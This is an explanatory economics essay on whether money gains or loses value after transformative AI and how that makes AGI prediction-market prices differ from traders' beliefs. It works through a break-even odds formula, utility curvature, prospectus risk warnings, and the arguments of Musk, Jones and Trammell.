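# Whether money gains or loses value in worlds with transformative AI, and what that does to AGI market prices

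## What an AGI contract pays, and three meanings of "the value of money"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some people bet on when it will arrive using prediction markets, which are exchanges for wagers on future events. An AGI contract on these markets pays $1 if a stated AGI event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Each contract has its own definition of the event. The opposite side of the bet, NO, pays $1 if the date passes without the event.

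The price of an AGI contract can differ from the probability that traders assign to AGI, because the contract pays in dollars and AGI might change what a dollar is worth to the winner. A trader who believes AGI has a 14% chance will pay less than 14 cents if they expect the winnings to be useless, and more if they expect to need them badly. People often quote a price of 14 cents as "a 14% chance of AGI", but traders may believe the probability is higher or lower.

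AGI could arrive without changing the value of money. A contract on AGI can pay without transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes living standards or human survival on a large and lasting scale. A company might announce AGI years before anyone's life looks different. Systems that meet no contract's definition of AGI might also upend the labour market. The worry about the value of dollars applies to the extent that traders expect AGI and transformative AI to arrive together.

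### Why people read the price as a probability

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has a contract called *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* It pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created AGI. In May 2026, the YES side cost 14 cents, which Polymarket explained on the contract's page as the crowd's belief that the event had a 14% chance.

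The reasoning behind that reading is simple. Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 30%. Over many bets like this one, a contract that pays $1 would bring in 30 cents on average, so at 14 cents it is a bargain. The trader buys, and the buying pushes the price up. Another trader thinks the chance is 5% and buys NO at 86 cents, which pushes the price of YES down. The price settles where the two pressures balance, somewhere among the traders' beliefs. (Fees and the wait for the money also matter a bit.)

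When contracts cover several dates, reading their prices the same way gives a probability for each period. Kalshi, a rival exchange, has a series on when OpenAI will announce AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency app, showed the series' prices in April 2026: 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Taken at face value, these prices imply that traders saw an 18% chance of the announcement coming in 2028 or 2029. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, a column for the technology news site The Information, suggests that such bets may hint at what people who follow AI closely expect.

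This arithmetic assumes that a dollar is worth the same to its owner whether or not the AGI event happens. But the YES holder collects only if it happens, and the NO holder collects only if it doesn't. If a dollar does its owner more good in one case than in the other, the pricing formula has to account for that difference rather than just average the winnings.

### What "money will be worthless" can mean

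People who say that money will be worthless after AGI may have any of three claims in mind.

One meaning concerns the price level, or what a dollar buys. If all prices rise tenfold, $1,000 buys what $100 bought before. If AI makes most goods cheap to produce, and central banks let prices fall, the same $1,000 buys more. In the extreme case, an economy could stop using prices and hand out goods by command or ration, and a dollar would buy nothing. Inflation and deflation after AGI concern the currency and leave out the person holding it.

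Another claim is about marginal utility, which is how much one more dollar improves its holder's life in a given situation. An extra $20 lets a hungry person eat dinner but makes no noticeable difference to a billionaire. Both face the same prices, so the difference comes from how much each already has and what each still lacks.

The remaining claim is about payment. A contract that promises $1,000 is worth something only if someone honours it. The exchange might fail, a government might freeze the account, or the holder might be dead. Expropriation is the loss of a financial claim because a state, a new regime or an AI system takes it or stops honouring it. A holder could go unpaid even if dollars remained good money for everyone else.

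These three can move in opposite directions, which is why the slogan causes confusion. A dollar can buy more than ever as prices fall, while the marginal utility of having another dollar also falls. And even if people never run out of needs, the exchange might not still be there.

### Cash, bonds, shares and machines

"Money" in these arguments also tends to mean wealth in general, and different kinds of wealth can gain or lose value very differently in the same world. Cash is a fixed number of dollars, so inflation reduces what it can buy. A bond is a borrower's promise to pay fixed numbers of dollars on fixed dates, so inflation hurts its holder too, and the borrower may also default. A company share is a claim on the profit left after the company has paid everyone else. Physical capital, meaning productive assets such as data centres, power stations and farmland, goes on producing for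 its owner whatever happens to the currency, provided that the owner keeps possession.

Suppose AI systems take over most accounting work while consumer prices double. Cash has lost half its buying power, and so have the fixed payments on an old bond. The owner of a data centre that runs the AI systems may be much richer, while the shareholders of an old accounting firm may have nothing. Shareholders of the AI company gain if the profits reach them, which depends on the terms of the shares. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a public purpose. Through a company of their own, its founders hold a single special share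 with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. Someone who buys an ordinary share gets a claim on the gains but little say over what happens to them.

An AGI contract pays cash, so a winner who wants capital has to buy it at the prices of that day. If the shares the winner wants have risen tenfold by then, $1,000 buys a tenth as many as it would have at the start. The belief that owners of capital will prosper is therefore not, by itself, a reason to want the payout. A trader who expected shares to rise that much could have bought them instead. The payout unit, meaning what a contract pays in, matters because a contract that paid in shares or computing time would be a different bet on the same event.

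### One payout in four worlds

Take a bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year and holds 1,000 YES contracts, which cost $140 at 14 cents each. A neighbour with the same job and salary holds 1,000 NO contracts, which cost $860. One of them is due $1,000. (The figures for incomes and prices below are made up, to show what changes and what doesn't.)

**If there is no AGI** by the contract's date, the neighbour collects $1,000. Both still have their jobs, prices have risen by the usual few percent, and the exchange pays promptly. The money is worth about a week's salary. None of the three values has changed, so this world is the baseline for the others.

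**Shared abundance.** AGI arrives, machines do most of the work, and governments spread the proceeds widely. Most prices fall to a fifth of what they were, and everyone receives an income that buys ten times what the bookkeeper's salary used to buy. The exchange pays the bookkeeper $1,000, which buys what $5,000 buys today. But the bookkeeper already has the house, the doctors and the holidays, and has little use for the money. The dollar buys more, payment is secure, and marginal utility has fallen. The fall in marginal utility is an assumption. If the bookkeeper still badly wants something that money can buy, marginal utility falls less, or even rises, since each dollar now buys five times as much.

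**Mass job loss with secure property.** Suppose AGI does bookkeeping for pennies and nobody shares out the gains. The bookkeeper now lives on $12,000 a year in benefits. Courts, banks and exchanges work as before, and the price level has hardly moved. The $1,000 arrives and equals a month's income. Without it, the bookkeeper might lose the flat. The marginal utility of money has risen, while the price level and the security of payment have hardly changed.

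In that same world, the bookkeeper's landlord might have grown rich from shares in AI companies and gain little from another $1,000. Marginal utility depends on a person's situation, so the same future can make YES contracts more attractive to one trader and less attractive to another.

**Seizure of private wealth.** AGI arrives, and whoever ends up in control takes private wealth or stops honouring claims to it. The bookkeeper has won under the terms of the contract, and the account shows $1,000, but the bookkeeper can't withdraw it. Payment has failed, even though shops may charge the same prices as before and an unemployed bookkeeper would be very glad of the money.

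"Seizure" also covers much milder events, some of which wouldn't affect an AGI contract. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the US government may take nearly any private property, including company stock, if it pays what the Constitution calls "just compensation". In Porcaro's simplest example, the government takes all 100 million shares of a company at $2 each, pays $200 million, and controls the company. The shareholders get cash but lose their stake in the company's future. Porcaro worries that the government might pay far less for Anthropic than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in its stock-market listing. Even then, someone holding an AGI contract on an exchange would still be owed the full $1,000. Conversely, an exchange could fail and lose its customers' money while company shares throughout the country remained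 valid.

### What AI companies have told their investors

The best-known doubt about money after AGI came from OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On its web page about this structure, OpenAI warned investors in the subsidiary that they could lose everything they put in. It advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

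That sentence could have any of the three meanings. The text around it is mostly about payment, and says the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. But the "role" of money could as easily refer to an economy that no longer runs on prices, or to investors who already have so much that they don't care about a return. The sentence is weak evidence of what will happen, because a company writes risk warnings partly to protect itself from investors' complaints, and a broad warning has little downside. It does show that OpenAI thought the question open enough to raise with investors.

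OpenAI's other terms assumed that dollars would still matter. Loui describes a cap on investors' returns, which in Microsoft's case was 100 times its investment, and such a cap would have little point if nobody wanted the money. Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's later restructuring, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely on an estimate by the economist Anton Korinek that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. Lovely cites OpenAI's warning about money as a reason to take such figures seriously. The warning does suggest that OpenAI expected something enormous, but if nobody knows what role money will play, we can't know what a quadrillion dollars would be good for.

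OpenAI has since removed the warning from its site. *Our structure* now describes the arrangement OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025, under which all holders own the same traditional stock and share in any rise in value. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held 26% at the time, worth about $130 billion. It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that gives it significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI succeeds in its mission, AGI will exist by then, so the nonprofit's claim would pay most in the kind of world where OpenAI once doubted the role of money.

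The AI prospectuses of 2026 contain warnings that sound at least as alarming. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They fill 38 pages of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

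*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports several risks that bear directly on a dollar's value to its holder. Anthropic warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, which is close to the world of mass job loss. It also warns that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover, which would leave valid claims unpaid, and of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which could leave nobody to collect. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks, although Porcaro thinks the filing may omit the danger of a seizure at a discount. These warnings concern who will hold wealth and whether claims will be paid, while OpenAI's old sentence went further and put money itself in doubt.

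Readers of the prospectus disagree about how seriously Anthropic means all this. Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company wants to sound as normal as it can. The document is long enough that both can be right. OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), and by October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the share sale in 2027. Investors will then be able to check whether OpenAI's prospectus repeats the line about money.

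### Three positions

People who expect shared abundance say extra money will become nearly useless because everyone will already have most of what it can buy. People who expect human labour to lose its market value say owning capital will matter more than ever because it will be the main remaining source of income. People who expect the legal and financial order to collapse say today's financial claims won't be honoured, even if a dollar might still be useful to anyone who had one.

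## How a dollar's later worth enters the price of a contract

A trader might think that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving and that a dollar will do half as much good after AGI as it would without it. For this trader, the fair price of a YES contract is 25 cents. A few lines of algebra give this price, and we can reverse them to infer a trader's belief from a market price if we know how much the trader expects a dollar to matter in each case.

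### The break-even price

Let π be the probability the trader assigns to AGI arriving, and p the price of YES. NO costs 1 − p, because one YES and one NO together always pay $1. Let k be the marginal utility of a dollar if AGI has arrived, divided by its marginal utility at the same date if AGI hasn't arrived. If k is 1, AGI doesn't change what a dollar is worth to the trader, and if k is 2, a dollar is worth twice as much to them if AGI has arrived.

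Suppose the trader has a dollar to bet. Spent on YES, it buys 1/p contracts, which pay 1/p dollars with probability π, and each of those dollars counts k times. Spent on NO, it buys 1/(1 − p) contracts, which pay with probability 1 − π, and those dollars count once. The trader is indifferent between the two sides when

πk / p = (1 − π) / (1 − p)

or, rearranged into odds,

p / (1 − p) = k × π / (1 − π).

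The odds in the price equal k times the odds in the trader's head. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. With k at 2, the price odds become 4 to 3, which is a price of 57 cents. Solving for the price gives

p = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

and solving for the belief gives

π = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

| k | Price of YES if the trader believes 40% | Belief behind a price of 45 cents | Belief behind a price of 14 cents |
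|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 cents | 89% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 25 cents | 62% | 25% |
| 1 | 40 cents | 45% | 14% |
| 2 | 57 cents | 29% | 8% |
| 10 | 87 cents | 8% | 2% |

The last column uses the price of Polymarket's OpenAI contract in May 2026, which was 14 cents. That price could come from a belief of 62% with a k of 0.1, or from a belief of 2% with a k of 10. We can't tell which from the price alone, because it depends only on the product of k and the odds implied by π. *Coherent Decision Analysis with Inseparable Probabilities and Utilities* (1995) reaches the same conclusion about small bets in general, finding that the bets people accept reveal only probabilities distorted by their "marginal utilities for money".

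Changes in price are easier to read than levels. If k stays the same, it cancels out of any comparison between two dates, so when the price odds double, the belief odds have doubled too. A move from 14 to 25 cents is roughly that. (News about AI could change k as well, of course, and then this doesn't work.)

### Why the cost of waiting drops out

A dollar that arrives in three years is worth less than a dollar today, even in an ordinary economy, because today's dollar can earn interest in the meantime. This difference has nothing to do with AGI, so k should exclude it.

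Gebele and Matthes (2026) measured this cost on Polymarket in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. In their best example, *Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?*, NO traded at about 96 cents for months. Few traders can have thought the Second Coming had a 4% chance. But someone who bought $1,000 of NO at that price would earn about 4.2%, and only after locking the money up for most of the year, so there was little reason to bid the price higher. Gebele and Matthes model each price as the expected payoff multiplied by a discount for the delay. Near-certain contracts generally trade at lower prices the further away settlement is, and adjusting for the discount removed roughly 48% to 88% of that pattern.

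The break-even condition avoids this problem by comparing YES with NO instead of with cash in hand. Both sides tie up a dollar until the same date, so the delay reduces their value by the same proportion and cancels out. Only k remains, the difference in what a dollar is worth in the two futures.

The cancellation applies when a trader is choosing a side, but not when they are deciding whether to bet at all. If the people who could correct a price prefer to keep their money elsewhere, as with the Second Coming contract, an unlikely YES can stay a few cents too expensive for years. Exchanges can shrink this error by paying interest on locked-up money. Kalshi pays it on collateral balances, and Polymarket has introduced 4% rewards on some long-dated contracts. The formula describes a market where such payments cover the cost of waiting and both sides collect on the same date. Some real AGI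 contracts don't guarantee a shared payout date.

### From consumption to k

To put a number on k, we need to know how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person consumes more. Economists usually describe this with a single number, the curvature γ. With curvature γ, marginal utility is proportional to consumption to the power −γ. So if AGI multiplies a person's consumption by g, and prices stay the same,

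k = g^(−γ).

If AGI multiplies someone's consumption by ten, k is 0.1 with curvature 1 and 0.01 with curvature 2. If AGI halves their consumption instead, k is 2 or 4, respectively. If they believe AGI has a 40% probability, these four values of k give prices of about 6, 1, 57 and 73 cents.

The comparison is between two versions of the same future date, one with AGI and one without. If ordinary growth will make everyone 20% richer by 2030 whether or not AGI arrives, that growth raises consumption in both versions and does not change k. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates. They apply the same principle to compare a dollar later with a dollar now. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save.

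If AGI also changes how much a dollar buys, k changes in the same proportion. In the world of shared abundance, the bookkeeper had ten times the consumption while prices fell to a fifth, so k is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 with curvature 1, and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 with curvature 2. If the bookkeeper had been sure of that world and had put AGI at 14%, YES would have been worth about 8 cents with curvature 1 and less than a cent with curvature 2. In the world of mass job loss, the bookkeeper went from $50,000 a year to $12,000 at steady prices, so k is about 4.2 with curvature 1 and 17 with curvature 2. With the same 14% belief, the break-even prices are 40 cents and 74 cents.

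Curvature has a large effect on the contract's price but is hard to measure. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, assume a value of 2 when they turn movements in bond yields into beliefs about growth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, compared people's stated probabilities with market prices. The curvature that best reconciled them was 1 or 2 for a survey about the stock market and 5 for a contest about American football, though they say this is not a particularly robust way to measure it. With curvature 5, a tenfold rise in consumption would reduce k to 0.00001, and the YES contract would be practically worthless at any believed probability short of near-certainty. The formula g^(−γ) also extrapolates from ordinary differences in income, since nobody has tested these curves on people who suddenly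 became ten times richer.

### Small bets and certain payment

The formula uses the value of k from before the trader bets. A large enough bet changes k, because winning makes the trader richer in the future where the contract pays. If the unemployed bookkeeper held 1,000 YES contracts, the payout would lower k only from about 4.2 to 3.9 with curvature 1. With 50,000 contracts bought at 14 cents, k would drop to about 0.8, and the bookkeeper would have gone from wanting more insurance against AGI to having too much. So the break-even price applies to the next small bet, and a trader whose break-even price starts far above the market price will keep buying until k falls enough to bring the two together.

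Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, study how to get experts to reveal a probability by offering them rewards, and they treat the size of the reward and the expert's outside stakes as separate problems. If the expert has nothing else riding on the event, which they call the "no-stakes condition", the stated probability approaches the believed one as the rewards shrink to zero. If the expert does have something else riding on it, the two can still differ. Someone who bets $5 on AGI still has a job, savings and perhaps a life at stake in the outcome, so making the contracts smaller doesn't bring k any closer to 1.

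The algebra still holds with these outside stakes. Cochrane (2001) points out in *Asset Pricing*, a standard graduate textbook, that the break-even condition for buying an asset holds whatever other income the investor has. A salary that AGI would wipe out enters the calculation through k.

The formula also assumes that the exchange pays whichever side wins, in full.

### The market's version of k

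Everything so far concerns one trader. The market-wide counterpart is the stochastic discount factor, the weight a dollar in each possible future has in market prices. To price any asset, multiply its payoff in each future by that future's weight, then average the results across all futures, counting the likelier ones more. Cochrane traces all of asset pricing back to this equation, usually written p = E(mx), where p is the price, E is the average, m is the weight and x is the payoff.

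For an AGI contract, the value of YES is the probability of AGI times the average weight in futures with AGI. The value of NO is the probability of no AGI times the average weight in futures without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds formula again, with k now the ratio of the two average weights. The part of the weight that reflects only waiting appears in both averages, so it cancels.

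Andrews and Farboodi also use this kind of ratio to study futures in which the weight is zero. Transformative AI could produce such a future by causing human extinction, so that nobody values a payout, or by letting everyone consume as much as they like. They show that when two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures where the weight is above zero, however likely the other futures are. If traders expected every AGI future to be one of those two kinds, YES would be worth nothing even if they were 99% sure that AGI was coming.

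The finance literature calls the weighted figure a "risk-neutral probability", and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) interprets prediction-market prices that way. A risk-neutral probability is the probability that would justify the price if traders cared only about their average winnings in dollars. For a trader with a belief of 40% and a k of 2, it is 57%. It equals the trader's belief when the event doesn't affect anyone's wealth. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) gives the example of a bet on whether the number of sunspots in some period will be odd or even.

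The formula holds exactly for a market of people who share one π and one k, but a single k for the whole market is a simplification. If people could freely insure themselves against AGI, those who expected to need dollars most would buy protection from those who expected to need them least, and among people with the same beliefs this trading would continue until their k values were equal. However, *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) lists AI risk and prediction-market events among the risks that investors can often hedge only in part, and calls a unique set of market weights unrealistic. So the bookkeeper and the landlord will probably still have different k values after trading.

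### The older argument about average beliefs

Economists argued in the 2000s about whether prediction-market prices are probabilities. They were worried about disagreement among traders, rather than a dollar's later worth, because it isn't obvious that a price should equal the average of traders' beliefs.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a contract's price needn't equal traders' average belief. Manski's traders have fixed budgets and care only about expected winnings, so each puts the entire budget on YES or on NO. Suppose YES costs 33 cents. Every YES contract must be matched by a NO contract, which costs 67 cents, so about a third of the money comes from people who believe the chance is above 33%, and two thirds from people who believe it is below. The price marks the dividing line between the two groups, but the average belief could be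 anywhere between 11% and 55%. In general, at a price of p, the average lies between p² and 2p − p², which for a 14-cent contract is between 2% and 26%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that real people don't bet everything they have. In their main model, traders have curvature 1, and the number of contracts each one buys is

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price)).

A trader's purchases rise linearly with their belief, so a trader whose belief is ten points above the price cancels out an equally rich one whose belief is ten points below. The price therefore settles exactly at the average belief. If wealth and beliefs are correlated, richer traders count for more in that average. With utility functions of other curvatures, the price doesn't exactly match the average, but it was typically within one percentage point of it when beliefs were spread over a range of ten points.

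They also used data from the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on President Bush's re-election cost 55 cents and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, the average belief that fitted both figures was between 54% and 59%. They concluded that Manski had described a worst case. In his final version, Manski acknowledges the result for curvature 1 but maintains that price generally depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that this was irrelevant because defenders of prediction markets had only said that prices predict events well, and Manski hadn't shown otherwise.

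I think it's fair to say Wolfers and Zitzewitz had the better of this for ordinary markets.

Their result depends, though, on the stated assumption that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet, so there is "no hedging motive". Manski's traders count every dollar equally, so their k is also 1. If all the traders in either model agreed on a probability, the price would equal it. With a k of 0.1, the price would be far below the probability they agreed on.

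Suppose everyone in the curvature-1 model would be g times as rich if the event happened, before counting any winnings. The same steps then give price odds equal to the odds of the average belief divided by g. This is the single-trader formula with the average belief in place of π and k equal to 1/g.

For elections, g is so close to 1 that neither side had to worry about it. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) estimated from presidential elections since 1880 that electing a Republican raises share values by 2% to 3%. Even if a trader's whole consumption rose by 3%, k would be 0.97 with curvature 1 and 0.94 with curvature 2. A contract on a Republican whose chances everyone put at 50% would then cost 49.3 or 48.5 cents, and fees could easily matter more than that difference. *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz,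 2012) noted that a contract's value as a hedge can push its price above the probability, but that the difference is small in most applications. If AGI made everyone ten times richer at unchanged prices, a contract on a 50% chance of AGI would cost 9 cents with curvature 1 and 1 cent with curvature 2.

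## The case that abundance makes extra money nearly useless, and whether wants run out

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spent much of 2026 saying that money will soon stop mattering. In July he told *The Economist* that this would happen by 2036. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quotes his reasoning: "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services." Musk thinks money will have no purpose once machines make more of both than anyone can consume. In September he predicted a "universal high income" and said that robots will build a castle for anyone who wants one, according to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*. In October he said that saving for the distant future is pointless, with a horizon of 10 to 20 years, according to Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion,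 Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless*.

Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Fox News in July that he agreed with Musk. Musk has a large stake in people believing him, since his Tesla pay package includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots.

If Musk is right, someone who wins $1,000 on an AGI contract will be someone who could already have had a castle.

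### A planet for the price of a house

Musk's statements are short on detail. Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, make a more careful argument in which money survives. They assume that people still use dollars after AGI, that property rights hold, and that today's savings remain intact. A planet might then cost what a house costs now. They argue that saving would still have been a poor plan, even though the money would buy far more than it does today.

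Someone who lives in a cheap flat to save half their salary gives up a lot of comfort today. In return, they will later own a whole planet instead of half of one, and it's hard to say what they would do with the other half.

Some wants go beyond comfort. A person who cares about how society is run, or about what happens to distant galaxies, could spend any amount. But after AGI that person will be bidding against everyone else who kept their savings, which is to say against most of the world's wealth. Today very few people spend money on influencing how AGI turns out, so a dollar for that purpose goes further now. (The later competition might be weaker than this suggests, because most wealth belongs to people who don't care about distant galaxies and may never start.)

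This argument directly lowers k for a trader with such aims. If AGI has arrived, the best time to spend is probably over, but if the contract's date passes without AGI, the trader can still use the winnings from NO to help influence what happens.

### Whether output explodes, and who gets it

Extra money becomes nearly useless to a trader if output grows enormously, the gains reach that trader, and marginal utility falls steeply as consumption rises.

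The argument for explosive growth is that robots could build more robots. If a fixed share of them always works on making new ones, their number grows exponentially even without better technology. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, notes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which shows that very fast reproduction is biologically possible. He takes the argument seriously but is far from certain of the result. He gives about a 1 in 3 chance that some good in fixed supply permanently holds growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. His median guess is that growth peaks at about ten times today's rate.

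Ten times today's growth rate would be roughly 20% a year, and at that pace incomes would take almost 13 years to grow tenfold. A contract that pays soon after a company announces AGI would pay long before then. The winner could spend the money while a dollar still does about as much good as it used to, so k would be close to 1. Abundance makes the payout less useful only if it comes before the winner can spend the money.

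Even if output explodes, the gains may go to someone else. Vinod Khosla, the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, replied that Musk's forecast would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He pointed readers to his 2024 essay, which warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. According to Lichtenberg, Khosla favours a universal basic income but doesn't predict that governments will adopt one. His reply is telling because he agrees with Musk about the technology and has invested heavily in it.

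International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reports that seven financial and technology experts told workers to keep planning for retirement. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, grants that cheaper services can help, but thinks changes in people's pay and biggest bills matter more. Planning for retirement is sound advice even for someone who thinks Musk is probably right, because a pension is worth most in the futures where he is wrong.

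In a 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell made an optimistic argument that doesn't rely on politics. He argued that if machines become good enough to do most work, they will also make most goods cheap very quickly, so even modest savings would buy a lot. This helps people with savings more than people who live on a salary, especially if nearly all income ends up going to owners of capital. Many people can also still badly want an extra dollar when growth is fast. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

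### Does well-being have a ceiling?

Suppose now that output explodes and the trader gets a full share. How much would another dollar matter?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, offers a way to put numbers on this. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, wanted to know how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, and found that the answer depends heavily on curvature. He measures consumption so that the US average today, about $40,000 a year, counts as 1, and he gives death a well-being of 0. With curvature 2, the well-being of a person with consumption c is then

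ū − 1/c.

As c grows, 1/c shrinks towards nothing, so well-being approaches ū but never passes it. Economists call such utility bounded.

To find ū, Jones uses the value Americans place on staying alive. A year of life is worth around $250,000 to them, or about six times a year's consumption. This puts today's well-being at 6 and ū at 7. Infinite consumption would therefore make the average American only a sixth better off, and a tenfold increase in consumption would bring 90% of that gain.

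With curvature 1, well-being is a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, so it has no ceiling. Each tenfold increase in consumption adds another 2.3 to well-being, however rich the person already is. The table compares the two cases, with k calculated assuming prices stay the same.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Well-being, curvature 2 | k, curvature 2 | Well-being, curvature 1 | k, curvature 1 |
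|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 0.0001 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 7 | 0 | No limit | 0 |

Jones's question is how long people should run AI that raises consumption but risks extinction, and the answer depends heavily on curvature. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. With curvature 1, people should run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With curvature 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

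But the ceiling on well-being matters less for the price of an AGI contract than one might expect. If someone has curvature 1, their well-being never levels off, but an extra dollar does them only a hundredth as much good once they consume a hundred times as much. So k could be 0.01 even if human wants are unlimited, as people sometimes say in reply to Musk.

The difference between the two curves shows up again when prices fall. In the planet argument, the saver has the same number of dollars as before, but each buys far more. Suppose each dollar buys B times as much, so that the saver's consumption also rises B-fold. Then

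k = B × B^(−γ) = B^(1−γ).

With curvature 1, k is exactly 1, whatever B is. After a millionfold increase, the dollar buys a million times as much, but each thing it buys matters a millionth as much, so the two effects cancel. With curvature 2 and the same increase, k is one millionth. The planet argument therefore holds only if curvature is above 1.

If the curvature of utility were 1, moving from half a planet to a whole one would improve a person's life as much as moving from $20,000 a year to $40,000 does today. Few people would believe that, which suggests the curvature is above 1. But a planet is a lot more land, which we already have, so the comparison doesn't cover things that nobody can buy yet.

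### New things to want

Curves like Jones's treat consumption as a single good that people have more or less of. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell illustrates the problem with imaginary economists in the Golden Horde, a Mongol state, where horses are the only thing to consume. They find that well-being rises with the number of horses but eventually levels off. This is correct for horses, but a middle-class person today seems better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else, so the finding doesn't establish a limit on human well-being in general.

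Trammell's model adds up the well-being a person gets from each good separately. Someone who spreads their spending evenly over a range of goods gets a marginal utility that depends on how much they have of *each*. If consumption doubles and the range of goods also doubles, they have the same amount of each good as before, and an extra dollar is worth just as much. If AGI multiplies consumption by g and the range of goods by n, at steady prices,

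k = (g/n)^(−γ).

Only goods that differ enough from the old ones count towards n. A loaf of bread twice as big doesn't count, because anyone could have bought two loaves.

The next table shows a trader who puts the chance of AGI at 40% and expects to consume ten times as much if it comes.

| Growth in the range of goods | k, curvature 1 | YES price | k, curvature 2 | YES price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
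| None | 0.1 | 6 cents | 0.01 | 1 cent |
| Twofold | 0.2 | 12 cents | 0.04 | 3 cents |
| Fivefold | 0.5 | 25 cents | 0.25 | 14 cents |
| Tenfold | 1 | 40 cents | 1 | 40 cents |
| Twentyfold | 2 | 57 cents | 4 | 73 cents |

In the bottom row, AGI makes everyone ten times richer, but YES still trades *above* the believed probability. This is because people spread their money over so many new things that they have less of each than before.

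Trammell gives a simpler example with two goods in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). Well-being is the logarithm of the amount of good 1, plus the amount of good 2. Each extra unit of good 1 therefore adds less than the last, while each unit of good 2 adds 1. At first only good 1 exists, and its quantity grows by 2% a year. When people have one unit each, a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year.

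People already have as much of good 1 as they want to buy, so they spend all their new income on good 2. After 14 years they have 1 unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2.

Trammell devised the example to show that GDP can be misleading. From year 14 on, he lets productivity in good 1 double every year while productivity in good 2 stays constant. Good 1 makes up only 1/67 of spending by then, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year, slower than before the breakthrough.

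We can also calculate k from the same example if we assume that each unit costs a dollar throughout the first 14 years. Without the breakthrough, people would have had 1.32 units of good 1 by year 14, and an extra dollar would have added 1/1.32, or 0.76, to their well-being. With it, an extra dollar buys a unit of good 2 and adds 1. So k is 1/0.76, or about 1.3, even though people consume some 50 times as much as they would have without the breakthrough. If the breakthrough had brought the same productivity but no good 2, people would have 67 units of good 1, an extra dollar would add 1/67, and k would be 0.02. A trader who gave the breakthrough a 40% chance would pay 47 cents for YES if it brought good 2 and about 1 cent if it didn't.

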